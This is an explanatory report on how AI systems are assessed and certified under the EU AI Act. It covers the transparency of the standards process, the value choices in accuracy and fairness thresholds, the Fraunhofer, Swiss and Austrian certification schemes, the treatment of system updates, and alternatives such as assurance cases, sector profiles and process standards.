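In its defence, the Commission says that private bodies write the standards but do not make the final decision. It checks each standard against the law before citing it, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards. The Commission also says that writing the standards requires industry's technical expertise, and that the companies that will use them can reasonably expect to help write them.

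These safeguards help, especially against a standard that contradicts the Act, but they are weaker where the Act allows several answers. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. If the law does not specify a fairness measure, a standard could favour any of several and still pass the review, even though choosing between them is a value choice whether or not it is called technical.

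The dispute over transparency concerns documents as well as people. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law" and that the public has an overriding interest in reading them. The Commission replied that the ruling covers a standard only once the Commission has cited it, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026 the Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public may also see minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

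Corporate Europe Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission answered that this would exclude the companies that build AI systems, which have much of the necessary expertise. That is a good argument against banning people with a commercial interest, but not against publishing who employs them. The Commission's only response about publishing this information was that somebody would have to assess the effect on the standards organisations' business model.

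The Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviews the finished standards meaningfully, and is working to involve civil society more. But she asked it to use the means it has to encourage the standards bodies to be more open, and made several suggestions.

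The Ombudsman's recommendations do not bind the Commission. If the standards bodies published minutes and affiliations, job applicants and patients would still have no vote on the standards, but groups representing them could see which alternatives the committee had rejected and who had argued against each one. Publication would be most useful while a draft is still open for comment, because under the accelerated procedure an objection may not lead to a change until the next edition.

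## Turning a property into a test with a pass mark

An assessor has to pass or fail a system, even if the standard leaves a choice open. Suppose a company wants a certificate that its phone app reliably detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Someone has to turn "reliably" into a criterion, choose a measurement, set a threshold and collect evidence.

| Step | Example | What someone has to decide |
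|---|---|---|
| Property | The app is reliable | Which uses and failures the claim covers |
| Criterion | It finds nearly all melanomas | Whether missed cancers matter more than false alarms |
| Measurement | Recall on 2,000 photographs that doctors have checked | Whose skin and which phones the photographs represent |
| Threshold | At least 95 per cent | How many missed cancers are acceptable |
| Evidence | A test report from an outside laboratory | How much uncertainty the certifier will tolerate |

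As with the bicycle helmet's limit of 300 g, more precise measurement cannot settle the threshold.

### Whether the test measures the right thing

A test has construct validity to the extent that it measures the property it is meant to measure. A mathematics exam full of long, difficult sentences partly measures reading ability, which lowers its construct validity.

The melanoma test could have similar weaknesses. If doctors took the photographs with clinic cameras, the result is weak evidence of how the app will perform on pictures that people take in their bathrooms. A less obvious problem arises if photographs of the same patient are in both the training data and the test set, because the app may score well only because it has learned what that patient's skin looks like. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) note in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* that putting all of a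 patient's images in one set or the other gives a better idea of how the app will perform on new patients, though it makes the test set harder to balance in other ways.

An assessor can look for such problems by varying something that should not matter, such as the phone, and checking whether the score changes. Later, the certifier can compare the apps' scores with how many cancers they miss in practice. If apps with higher scores miss just as many as those with lower scores, the test is not measuring what it was meant to measure.

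Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue, the *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, warns that something is always lost when people turn a goal such as "customer satisfaction" into metrics and targets. It recommends using many metrics, so that developers do not optimise a system for only one. A certifier can also give the tested property a more modest name, because the same test supports "finds 95 per cent of melanomas in clinic photographs" much better than it supports "reliable".

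### The choices in "accurate enough"

The Commission's request for standards defines accuracy in the AI Act's phrase "appropriate level of accuracy" as the ability to do the intended task, not the share of correct answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold.

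They illustrate the choice of metric with a skin cancer app that claims 99.8 per cent accuracy. Because melanoma is rare, an app can be highly accurate and still miss it, just as software can be highly accurate without ever reporting a pedestrian. A developer could instead count each missed cancer as, say, 50 false alarms. But this assumes that a possible death and a wasted appointment can be weighed on the same scale, which is ethically controversial.

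If a provider uses several metrics, it has to balance them. One common method combines precision *P* and recall *R* into an F-score:

F = (1 + β²)*PR* / (β²*P* + *R*)

A larger β gives recall more weight in the F-score. Suppose that for every 100 people with melanoma, app A finds 95 and raises 143 false alarms, while app B finds 70 and raises 30. With β = 1, A scores 0.56 and B scores 0.70. With β = 2, A scores 0.74 and B still scores 0.70, so the choice of β determines which app scores higher. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that outsiders would struggle to tell from an F-score how much weight each metric received. Reporting precision and recall separately is clearer, but then each needs its own threshold.

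The choice of test cases matters as well. If the sample has to represent two sexes, four ethnic groups and five age groups in the right proportions, the provider has 40 combinations to fill. If 100 of the 2,000 photographs show melanomas, that leaves an average of 2.5 melanomas per combination. Developers often balance each characteristic only separately, and the test may then not show that the app works badly for, say, older black women. The overall recall is also imprecise, because it is measured on only the 100 melanomas. If the app finds 95 of them, the 95 per cent interval for its recall runs from about 89 to 98 per cent.

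To set the threshold, a provider might compare the app with people who do the same job, but it must then choose between the average dermatologist and the best one. The right level also depends on the app's role. An app that replaces dermatologists' check-ups should outperform them. A lower level may be enough if the app only supplements visits to a family doctor, who would still examine anything suspicious. If the app does something nobody did before, the provider has no human performance to compare it with and must decide directly how much harm is tolerable.

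### Why a general standard cannot set the pass mark

A horizontal standard covers uses so different that one threshold cannot suit them all, such as a cancer app and software that sorts holiday photographs. The Fraunhofer catalogue sets no thresholds for this reason. Its example is handwriting recognition, where an error matters less if the software suggests how to complete a word than if it verifies signatures on contracts. The bicycle helmet standard could use a single figure because all bicycle helmets do much the same job.

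Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and that scientists do not agree on acceptable error rates across fields. They expect the European standard on accuracy and robustness to explain how to choose and document a metric, but to leave providers to choose the numbers and enforcement authorities to judge whether they were acceptable. The standards committee is also preparing technical reports on computer vision and language tasks. These are unlikely to settle which error rates are acceptable, since computer vision includes both the cancer app and the photo software.

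This argument rules out a universal pass mark, but some rules could still apply in every field. A horizontal standard could require providers to set their thresholds before testing, to meet them in every group of users, and to count a threshold as met only if the whole confidence interval lies above it. It could also require a system to outperform one that gives everybody the same answer. A sector profile could then supply the numbers.

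### The Fraunhofer catalogue step by step

The Fraunhofer catalogue instead has providers or assessors set targets for each system and justify them in writing. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Describe the system's task, structure and intended setting, and the settings where nobody should use it.
2. For each of the six dimensions, rate the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to the damage a failure could do. A low rating ends the examination of that dimension.
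3. Divide each remaining dimension into risk areas, identify the risks in each area and state what would reduce them to an acceptable level.
4. Turn these objectives into criteria, if possible with metrics and target intervals, and give reasons for both.
5. Document the measures taken in the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and daily operation. The evidence may be a document, a test report or a description of a process.
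6. Compare the results with the targets and record every shortfall.
7. Judge the remaining risks in each dimension and then across all six, as described in an earlier section.

The catalogue does not allow a low rating for reliability. If a system's errors did no harm, a program that produced random outputs could replace it, and there would be little point in assessing it.

For fairness, the provider first considers whether the system could disadvantage people because of their ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age or sexual identity. It then has to say which differences in treatment are acceptable. An insurer might justify basing prices on age, for example, but the catalogue calls basing car insurance prices on gender undesirable. Next, the provider chooses one or more fairness definitions, for which the catalogue offers 19 suggestions. It also sets target intervals, but a system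 that misses one does not automatically fail.

Value judgements therefore affect the protection rating, the differences considered acceptable, the targets and the treatment of shortfalls. An outside assessor can challenge the written reasons. The catalogue places the targets before the evidence, but a provider that has already tested its system could choose targets it knows it can meet.

The procedure is also laborious. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) calls the catalogue the most comprehensive guideline for trustworthy AI, but says its size can make it cumbersome to use. It adds that developers who want to check their data have to look through all six dimensions.

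### A film that responds to faces

*Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2025) applies the catalogue to software from an art installation called RIOT. A visitor watches a film about a riot while a webcam records their face. The software classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

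The team rated the need for protection as medium in four dimensions and low in two, transparency and "safety and security". It examined only reliability and fairness. It judged that the software could pass the reliability assessment after better testing and documentation, but would need much more work to pass the fairness assessment because nobody had defined the groups or metrics. The original developers no longer worked on the software, so the team could record these problems but not get them fixed.

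In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (January 2026), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald reported that they had rebuilt and improved the model, then assessed it again on the same two dimensions. The improved model passed both in this self-assessment.

| | Rebuilt model | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable parameters | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Source of the accuracy figure | Validation images from two datasets | Test images from an enlarged collection of three datasets |
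| Mean confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |

The two accuracy figures are not directly comparable. The team used the validation images to decide when to stop training the rebuilt model, which tends to inflate the score slightly. For the improved model, they added a third dataset and halved the number of calm faces, so the test may have become easier or harder. Some of the 14-point gain could come from these changes. Running both models on the same unseen images would show how much.

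The rebuilt model may not represent the original software well either, since the original had 15,640 parameters, about nine times as many. Autischer and colleagues accept that the two may behave differently in some cases, but say this does not matter for a study of the certification process. That is reasonable, but it means the table does not show how much better the rebuilt model is than the one in the installation.

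#### Who set the limits

The team compared the 68.19 per cent with a minimum of 60 per cent. The catalogue contains no thresholds, so the team must have chosen this minimum itself, and the paper gives no reason for it. Random guessing among four emotions would score 25 per cent. A minimum of 60 per cent may be enough for an artwork, where a mistake leads to an odd turn in the plot, but it would be alarming in software that helped police to judge a suspect.

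The fairness limits are even less clear. The model was right for 69.78 per cent of female faces and 66.22 per cent of male faces. The largest gap between racial groups was 7.85 percentage points, which the team called acceptable without saying what gap would have been too large. Accuracy exceeded 68 per cent for people up to 69 but was 45.61 per cent for those aged 70 or over, well below the 60 per cent minimum for the system as a whole.

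The team passed the model on fairness anyway. It could not find more training images of people over 70, and it said they were not the main audience for the installation. It also said the problem would have to be solved before the model could be certified for other uses. The catalogue allows an assessor to accept a documented shortfall, so the pass does not necessarily break its rules. But the catalogue also lists age as a typical ground of discrimination, and an older visitor to an art festival may well stand in front of the film. A certificate that simply called the system fair would mislead people over 70, though it could truthfully state that the system works poorly for them.

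The group figures are also somewhat uncertain. For example, the result for the oldest group is what 26 correct answers on 57 images would give. With so few images, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 33 to 59 per cent, which is still below the minimum. Software also guessed at least some of the labels for race, gender and age. The study of car insurance in North Carolina showed that guessed labels can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is.

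#### Confidence is not reliability

The team also treated the rise in confidence as evidence of reliability. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. The rebuilt model's confidence of 27 per cent was close to the 25 per cent that an even split across the four emotions would give. The accuracy figures had not shown this, and the team found it only by testing the model.

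High confidence is useful only if it matches accuracy. If the 78.7 per cent is an average over all the test images, the improved model's confidence was about 10.5 points higher than its accuracy, so someone who relied on it would trust the model too much. It was still closer to the right level than the rebuilt model's confidence, which was about 27 points lower than its accuracy.

The Fraunhofer catalogue includes measures that would have tested this, such as the expected calibration error, which Autischer and colleagues do not report. To calculate it, an assessor groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. The result cannot be smaller than the gap across all answers, so it would be at least 0.105 here.

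A developer could also easily meet a minimum confidence requirement without improving the model. Suppose a model gives the four emotions probabilities of 27, 25, 24 and 24 per cent. If the developer raises each number to the 24th power and rescales the results to add up to 100, they become about 78, 12, 5 and 5. The model still chooses the same emotion for every face, so its accuracy does not change. A minimum confidence requirement therefore has poor construct validity as a test of reliability.

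The accuracy test measures only whether the software agrees with the label on a photograph, but the film is supposed to respond to what the visitor feels. If a frightened visitor keeps a calm face, software that reports "calm" would match the label but get the emotion wrong.

The exercise did lead to better software and records. The fairness questions led the team to collect information about groups that the original data lacked and to test the model on altered images. Accuracy stayed above 66 per cent for most changes, including simulated head coverings, but fell to 54.89 per cent for blurred images. The results support Autischer and colleagues' conclusion that the catalogue is a good guide during development but cannot establish compliance with the AI Act.

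### Schemes in Switzerland and Austria

Researchers at Zurich University of Applied Sciences and the certification company CertX have developed a scheme that links requirements more closely to technical tests. *AI Assessment in Practice*, by Forster, Schilling and colleagues, describes how they derived the scheme's objectives from 38 laws, standards and guidance documents, and identified 95 technical methods for checking a model. They selected 50 of the methods for trials, based partly on relevance and how much computing each required.

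The scheme is meant to certify an AI system from design to operation. The applicant rates the system's risk and the certifier checks the rating. The scheme has 139 objectives, each with one or more "means of compliance", which may be processes, documents or technical tests. Human oversight accounts for 62 of the objectives, reliability for 36 and safety for only two. Objectives for fairness and data privacy had not yet been added, so a certificate under this version would not be evidence of either.

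Denzel, Brunner and colleagues, in *Towards the Certification of AI-based Systems*, apply some of the objectives to a model that classifies pictures of skin lesions. One objective is to verify the model under the conditions expected in use, so they simulated camera noise and changes in brightness. They made 1,000 versions of every test picture at each level and measured accuracy and expected calibration error.

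| Simulated disturbance | Mean accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 71.3% ± 13 points | 0.10 |
| Strong noise | 69.7% ± 21 points | 0.16 |
| Strong noise and brightness change | 67.5% ± 35 points | 0.21 |

The model's confidence became less trustworthy as conditions got worse, which the accuracy column alone does not show. But the last interval extends to 102.5 per cent, which is impossible for an accuracy, and it is so wide that an assessor could hardly tell whether the model met a given threshold. The example also includes no threshold. Under the Swiss scheme too, the applicant defines the expected performance and justifies its choice of metrics.

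The Swiss team has tried the scheme on two industrial uses, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. Neither paper mentions a certificate issued under the scheme.

The Austrian scheme, TRUSTED AI, is already on sale. The testing company TÜV AUSTRIA issues the certificates, and TRUSTIFAI, its joint venture with a software research centre and the Johannes Kepler University Linz, developed the scheme. According to the company's press release, APA-OTS's *Vertrauenswürdige KI* (2026), the scheme assesses whether an AI system has the quality needed for a defined use. It covers performance, robustness, reliability, secure software development, data protection and responsible use.

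The press release describes the method as proven in "numerous" projects but gives no figures for how many systems have passed or failed. When Autischer and colleagues looked for a catalogue to use in 2025, they found that TÜV AUSTRIA had published only a summary of its catalogue. The summary covered supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and focused at first on low-risk uses. Without the full criteria, a customer cannot tell how demanding a certificate is. The joint venture also offers to identify gaps in a company's system before certification. Since TÜV AUSTRIA is a partner in the venture, customers have reason to ask how it separates advising from certifying.

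### Whether different assessors would agree

One aim of turning a property into a test is for different assessors to reach the same result, but none of these trials checked whether they would. Only Autischer and colleagues assessed the emotion software, and neither paper on the Swiss scheme reports a comparison between assessors. TRUSTIFAI says it aims for reproducible procedures, but its press release gives no results.

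Assessors could disagree about the emotion software. A second assessor might rate transparency as medium, because visitors may not know why the film changed, and would then have to examine a dimension that the first team skipped. That assessor might also refuse to pass a model that is right less than half the time for people over 70. Such disagreements are more likely because, as Autischer and colleagues found, the catalogue contains many detailed questions but little guidance on how to answer them.

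A certifier could measure agreement by having two teams assess the same systems separately. The share of matching verdicts could be misleading, because two teams that each passed 90 per cent of systems at random would agree 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Researchers often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the teams each passed 90 of 100 systems and agreed on 88, kappa would be (0.88 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), about 0.33.

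Running the comparison twice would help, once with the metrics and thresholds already fixed and once with each team choosing its own. If the teams agreed only when these were fixed, the certifier would need clearer rules for setting thresholds, because better laboratory methods would not solve the problem.

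## Alternatives to a fixed list of properties

Fixed metrics and thresholds help assessors agree about one version of a system in one use, but they are less helpful when a system changes after certification or when a general-purpose model has no single intended use.

### When an updated system is still the one certified

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, by Andrea Ferrario, describes a hypothetical hospital emergency department that uses a triage assistant to sort patients into high and low priority. The provider has sold the assistant to twelve hospitals and updates it every month. When a respiratory disease breaks out and affects older patients most, the provider retrains the model on new hospital data, adds fairness constraints to protect older people and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not supervise.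 Accuracy stays stable, but doctors find that the explanations have become useless for talking to patients' families. The provider insists that this is still the same system, while many doctors want a full reassessment.

The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning an unplanned change that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Planned retraining is exempt, but a plan to "retrain the model every month", with no further detail, would exempt almost any change. A useful plan would specify which data the provider may add, which features it may alter and how far each measured property may change.

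Ferrario proposes a stricter test, under which a system remains the same only if three things do:

- its technical function, here sorting patients by urgency;
- its "trustworthiness profile", the set of commitments it has to meet, such as accuracy, fairness and explainability;
- its "trustworthiness level", a single value for how well it meets them overall.

The new fairness constraints and explanations change the profile, so the hospital has a new system unless the provider had planned for them. If applied literally, the test would also make a system new whenever it improved. Ferrario avoids this by dividing the level into a few broad bands and ignoring movement within a band. He also accepts a temporary decline in one quality if the others remain high. That is risky in triage, because clearer explanations could then make up for more missed emergencies among older patients. A certifier could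 prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each quality and each age group.

The certifier must also compare each update with the version it certified, not with the previous month's. Suppose the assistant recognised 95 per cent of urgent cases when it was certified and loses 0.3 percentage points with each monthly update. A rule that allowed a drop of half a point from one month to the next would pass every version, yet after a year the assistant would recognise only 91.4 per cent. Monthly tests might not reveal the decline, because with 400 urgent cases in each test, the standard error is about 1.1 points, several times the monthly loss.

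A related question is whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. If each hospital's copy learned from its own patients, the provider would produce 144 versions in a year, and a test in one hospital might be poor evidence about the others. The Act has no rule for deciding this for high-risk systems that are not part of a regulated product. Ferrario would apply the same three conditions. In his example, an authority wants to buy face recognition for two airports, and the vendor offers two systems built on the same models, one of them faster and more expensive. They are different systems if speed belongs in the profile, and may be the same if it does not. So people have to agree on a list of properties before anyone can apply the conditions, which leads back to the disagreements described earlier.

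### Models without a single purpose

The test is even harder to apply to a general-purpose language model. Its technical function is to generate text from prompts, whether it is drafting a letter or advising a suicidal teenager. If assessors define its purpose that broadly, almost no change will count as a change of purpose. But if they define it by the role the model plays, any user can change the purpose by typing "act as my therapist".

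Ferrario recommends that providers document such a model's technical function, practical uses and social roles, list the uses that do not comply, and test the model in different roles before release. This would help, but no provider can list every role. A certifier could instead certify a particular application, such as a hospital's triage assistant built on the model. The hospital could then test the assistant against a stated purpose, though the assistant might change whenever the supplier updated the model.

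### A few very general properties

Aviation software normally has to satisfy a detailed standard, DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration introduced three "overarching properties" as an alternative that might suit machine learning better. Two of them, intent and correctness, came up earlier in connection with the pedestrian detector. The third, innocuity, requires that any part of the system not needed for the intended behaviour has no unacceptable effect on safety. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) sums up the three as being specified correctly, doing the right things and doing no wrong.

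Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains their history and philosophy for NASA, but the document is not official guidance.

In Ferrario's example, the triage process aims to save as many years of life as possible, which tends to favour young patients over old ones. Someone assessing intent can check whether the specification matches this aim. But a geriatrician may reject the aim itself, and the intent property does not determine whose wishes count.

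Updates raise another difficulty. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* that the training data of a machine learning component could be considered detailed requirements for its behaviour. If so, retraining the triage assistant on new records partly changes its specification, and every month the assessor has to check again what the system is intended to do, as well as whether it does it correctly.

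Innocuity is useful for general-purpose models because it covers abilities that the application does not need. A triage assistant built on a language model might also recommend drug doses if a nurse asked. A list of triage properties might omit this ability, but innocuity requires the provider to show that it does no unacceptable harm. In ordinary software, engineers can look for code that is not needed to meet any requirement. They usually cannot tell which parts of a neural network are unnecessary, so they have to rely on tests and outside restrictions.

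*Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Systems for Safety Critical Applications in Aerospace* (2024) applies the three properties to software that learns by trial and error. It also proposes a run-time assurance switch, which hands control to simpler, trusted software when the learned component leaves its permitted limits. The hospital could similarly give high priority to anyone with a dangerously low blood oxygen level, whatever the assistant recommends.

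Critics say the three properties are too abstract to be practical, which *From Skepticism to Understanding* lists as one of five misconceptions about them. The properties come with definitions, assumptions and constraints, and *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives guidance on arguing that a system has them. This is a reasonable reply in aviation, where airlines, passengers and regulators mostly want the same thing from a flight control system. It is less convincing for triage, where much of the disagreement is about what the system should do, and the "intent" property does not resolve that disagreement.

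### An argument written for each system

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a claimed property in a stated setting. Leslie and colleagues divide the work into three steps, which a team may have to repeat. The team first sets goals, such as safety or fairness, and works out which properties the system needs to meet them. It then builds these properties into the system's design, development and use, and finally collects evidence that it has done so.

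For the triage assistant, part of the case might look like this:

- **Claim:** the assistant does not make waiting more dangerous for older patients.
- **Argument:** it recognises urgent cases about equally well at every age, and nurses reassess everyone who has waited for an hour.
- **Evidence:** test results by age group, and records of how often the reassessments took place.

This is more informative than a pass for "fairness" because a reader can dispute any part of it. For example, a doctor might point out that an hour is too long for a patient with sepsis.

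Methods for writing such cases already exist. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes one, AMLAS, whose six stages run in parallel with the development of a machine learning component. AMLAS covers components that learn from labelled examples before release, so it would not be enough for a model that keeps learning after release.

The argument can also remain useful after an update. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers revise the case when they retrain a model, change the data pipeline or find that operating conditions have changed. If an update changed only the explanations, the records of nurses' reassessments would still be good evidence, but the provider would need to check whether nurses had started to trust the assistant more. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) goes further with a "dynamic" assurance case for an aviation system,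 in which software calculates confidence in specified properties during operation. A hospital could do this only in part, because it can see immediately that the share of patients over 80 has doubled but may not learn for hours or days that the assistant missed an emergency.

The most serious weakness of assurance cases is that the people who write them usually want the system to pass. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway.

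Defenders can reply that a written argument at least exposes such assumptions, whereas a list of passed tests may not. That helps only if someone independent has the time and skill to look for them. Bisconti and Galisai say that assessors need a common template and vocabulary to understand and challenge a provider's logic. A certifier could also pay a second team to find the claim most likely to be false, and could require every triage case to include certain claims. Otherwise a provider could write an excellent case about accuracy and leave out older patients.

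### A general standard completed by sector profiles

Another option is to keep a general list of properties but let experts in each field set the required values. Bisconti and Galisai give triage as an example. A horizontal (cross-sector) standard would describe how to test robustness and calibration. A clinical profile would set minimums for sensitivity (the share of urgent patients the system correctly identifies) and specificity (the share of non-urgent patients it correctly identifies), and would require the system's confidence estimates to match its accuracy in specified demographic groups. A rail profile could use the same tests with different limits, so laboratories could reuse their tools and skills.

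The profile would also state how common urgent cases may be, because this affects how often the assistant is right when it marks a patient as high priority. Suppose the assistant has a sensitivity of 95 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. If 20 per cent of patients are urgent, about 70 per cent of those it marks as high priority will be urgent. If only 5 per cent are urgent, the figure falls to 33 per cent, and nurses may start to ignore the alarms even though the software has not changed.

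IT security has worked in a similar way since the 1990s. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, a "protection profile" sets out the requirements for a type of product, such as a firewall or a smart card. It lists the expected threats, the assumptions about the setting and the requirements selected from a general catalogue. A vendor then writes a "security target" for its product, and a laboratory evaluates the product against that target.

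Many requirements in protection profiles concern functions, such as logging failed sign-in attempts. A sector profile for AI would have to cover more than that, and one for clinical use would need statistical limits and have to address fairness. Frequent updates would also cause trouble, because a Common Criteria certificate covers a particular version and configuration, and a vendor has to follow a separate procedure to extend it to a patched version. That is easier to manage for a smart card than for an assistant that changes every month.

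A strict profile can also be wrong for the setting where a system is used. In 2002 Windows 2000 earned a Common Criteria certificate under a profile that assumed users were not hostile, although many customers connected it to the internet. A triage profile written for large city hospitals might assume that a doctor is always nearby to correct mistakes.

Written assumptions still give buyers something to check. A rural hospital that reads "a doctor is available within five minutes" can see that the certificate does not cover its night shift. This is better than a horizontal standard under which each provider chooses its own limits. However, a small committee of specialists would then make the value choices, so patients would need a place on it. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the authorities for health and for digital technology might each assume that the other was checking a safeguard.

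### Certifying how the organisation works

A certifier can avoid many of the problems that updates cause by certifying the organisation that makes the updates, because its procedures change less often than its models. For example, France's national metrology laboratory, LNE, certifies machine learning processes. The two most important standards of this kind are ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, and EN 18286, which CEN and CENELEC adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. In October, EN 18286 became the first harmonised standard for the AI Act.

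An organisation that follows ISO/IEC 42001 adopts a policy and objectives for AI, assesses risks and effects on people, and selects measures to deal with them. It then audits itself, and its managers review the results. EN 18286 has a narrower purpose. In the October 2025 draft, CEN-CENELEC explain that "quality" can be understood as compliance with all the AI Act's requirements for providers. adamleonsmith writes in the newsletter article *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that this surprises many people unfamiliar with quality management in regulated industries.

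| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Providers of AI systems |
| Main aim | Managing AI in line with the organisation's objectives | Complying with the AI Act |
| Choice of measures | The organisation selects controls, compares them with a reference list and justifies omissions | The provider may not simply choose from a list |
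| Typical contents | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Compliance strategy, data management, testing, control of changes, monitoring after sale, reporting of serious incidents |
| Legal effect under the AI Act | No presumption of conformity | Presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management |

The two are compatible. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* tells organisations that already follow ISO/IEC 42001 how to build on their existing system.

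CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the standard's effect by declaring that it "changes everything". A provider that follows the standard gains no presumption that its system is accurate or robust, or that people can oversee it. Those requirements are in other articles, and the standards for them are late. Most providers may also check their own quality management, just as they may assess their own systems.

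#### Why process was easier to agree on

The committee approved the project for EN 18286 in October 2024 and finished the standard 21 months later. Bisconti and Galisai's analysis suggests one reason this was possible. A general standard cannot set one threshold for every use, but it can require each provider to set and justify its own. Experts who would never agree on a threshold, such as an acceptable rate of missed emergencies, can still agree that providers should document one.

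The draft also had more to build on. Article 17 lists what a quality management system must contain, and other industries have used such systems for decades. The draft includes tables that match its clauses to ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. No comparable model existed for testing whether an AI system is fair.

The draft also leaves some difficult questions outside its binding text. Its annex on consulting interested parties about fundamental rights is "informative", which means it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

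#### What a good process proves

The main objection, raised at the start, is that a careful organisation may still make a bad product. Supporters can point to aviation, where software has an excellent safety record under DO-178C, a standard that mostly covers how engineers develop and check software. But aviation also has experienced regulators, thorough accident investigations and decades of practice, so it is unclear how much the standard contributes to that record.

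A better reply is that providers can control some dangers only through a process. No test before release can show that a provider will notice an outbreak six months later, withdraw a bad update or warn the other eleven hospitals. Process certification is therefore a sensible addition to product tests for any system that changes often, but a poor substitute for them.

### One triage update under all four

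Suppose the provider tests this month's update of the triage assistant on 1,000 urgent cases, 200 of them patients over 80.

| Missed urgent cases | Certified version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients aged 80 or under (800) | 36 | 16 |
| Patients over 80 (200) | 14 | 24 |
| All patients (1,000) | 50 | 40 |

The update raises overall sensitivity from 95 to 96 per cent but lowers it from 93 to 88 per cent among patients over 80. Each alternative would handle the update differently.

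| Alternative | What the assessor asks about the update | Property judgements that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Overarching properties | Does it still do what people want, and nothing harmful besides? | Whether to save the most lives, save the most years of life or protect each age group equally; which side effects are unacceptable |
| Assurance case | Does the evidence still support every claim? | Which claims the case must include, and how strong the evidence must be |
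| Sector profile | Does it meet the limits for triage? | Where to set the limits, and for which groups |
| Process certification | Did the provider follow its procedure for changes? | Which differences the provider must measure, and how large a loss should stop a release |

If the system is meant to miss as few emergencies as possible, the update does this better than the old version. If it is meant to protect each age group equally, the update fails on correctness. An assurance case that included the claim about older patients would no longer hold, but one that mentioned only overall sensitivity would look stronger. A sector profile with a minimum of 90 per cent in every age group would stop the release, while one with a single minimum of 95 per cent across all patients would allow it. An auditor who certified only the process would accept either decision if the provider had followed its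 own rules.

The assessor also has to decide how much evidence to demand. If the provider used different patients to test the two versions, the five-point fall among the over-80s has a standard error of about three points, so it could be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same patients or waiting for more cases would make the comparison more precise. But the provider may release the next version while the hospital waits.

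The alternatives can be combined. Bisconti and Galisai propose that a provider run a quality management system, maintain an assurance case for each product, and decide in advance which changes require a new evaluation. A clinical profile could supply the limits, and innocuity could cover abilities nobody asked for. Whoever writes the profile would still have to decide whether missing ten more patients over 80 is justified if the system misses 20 fewer younger patients.
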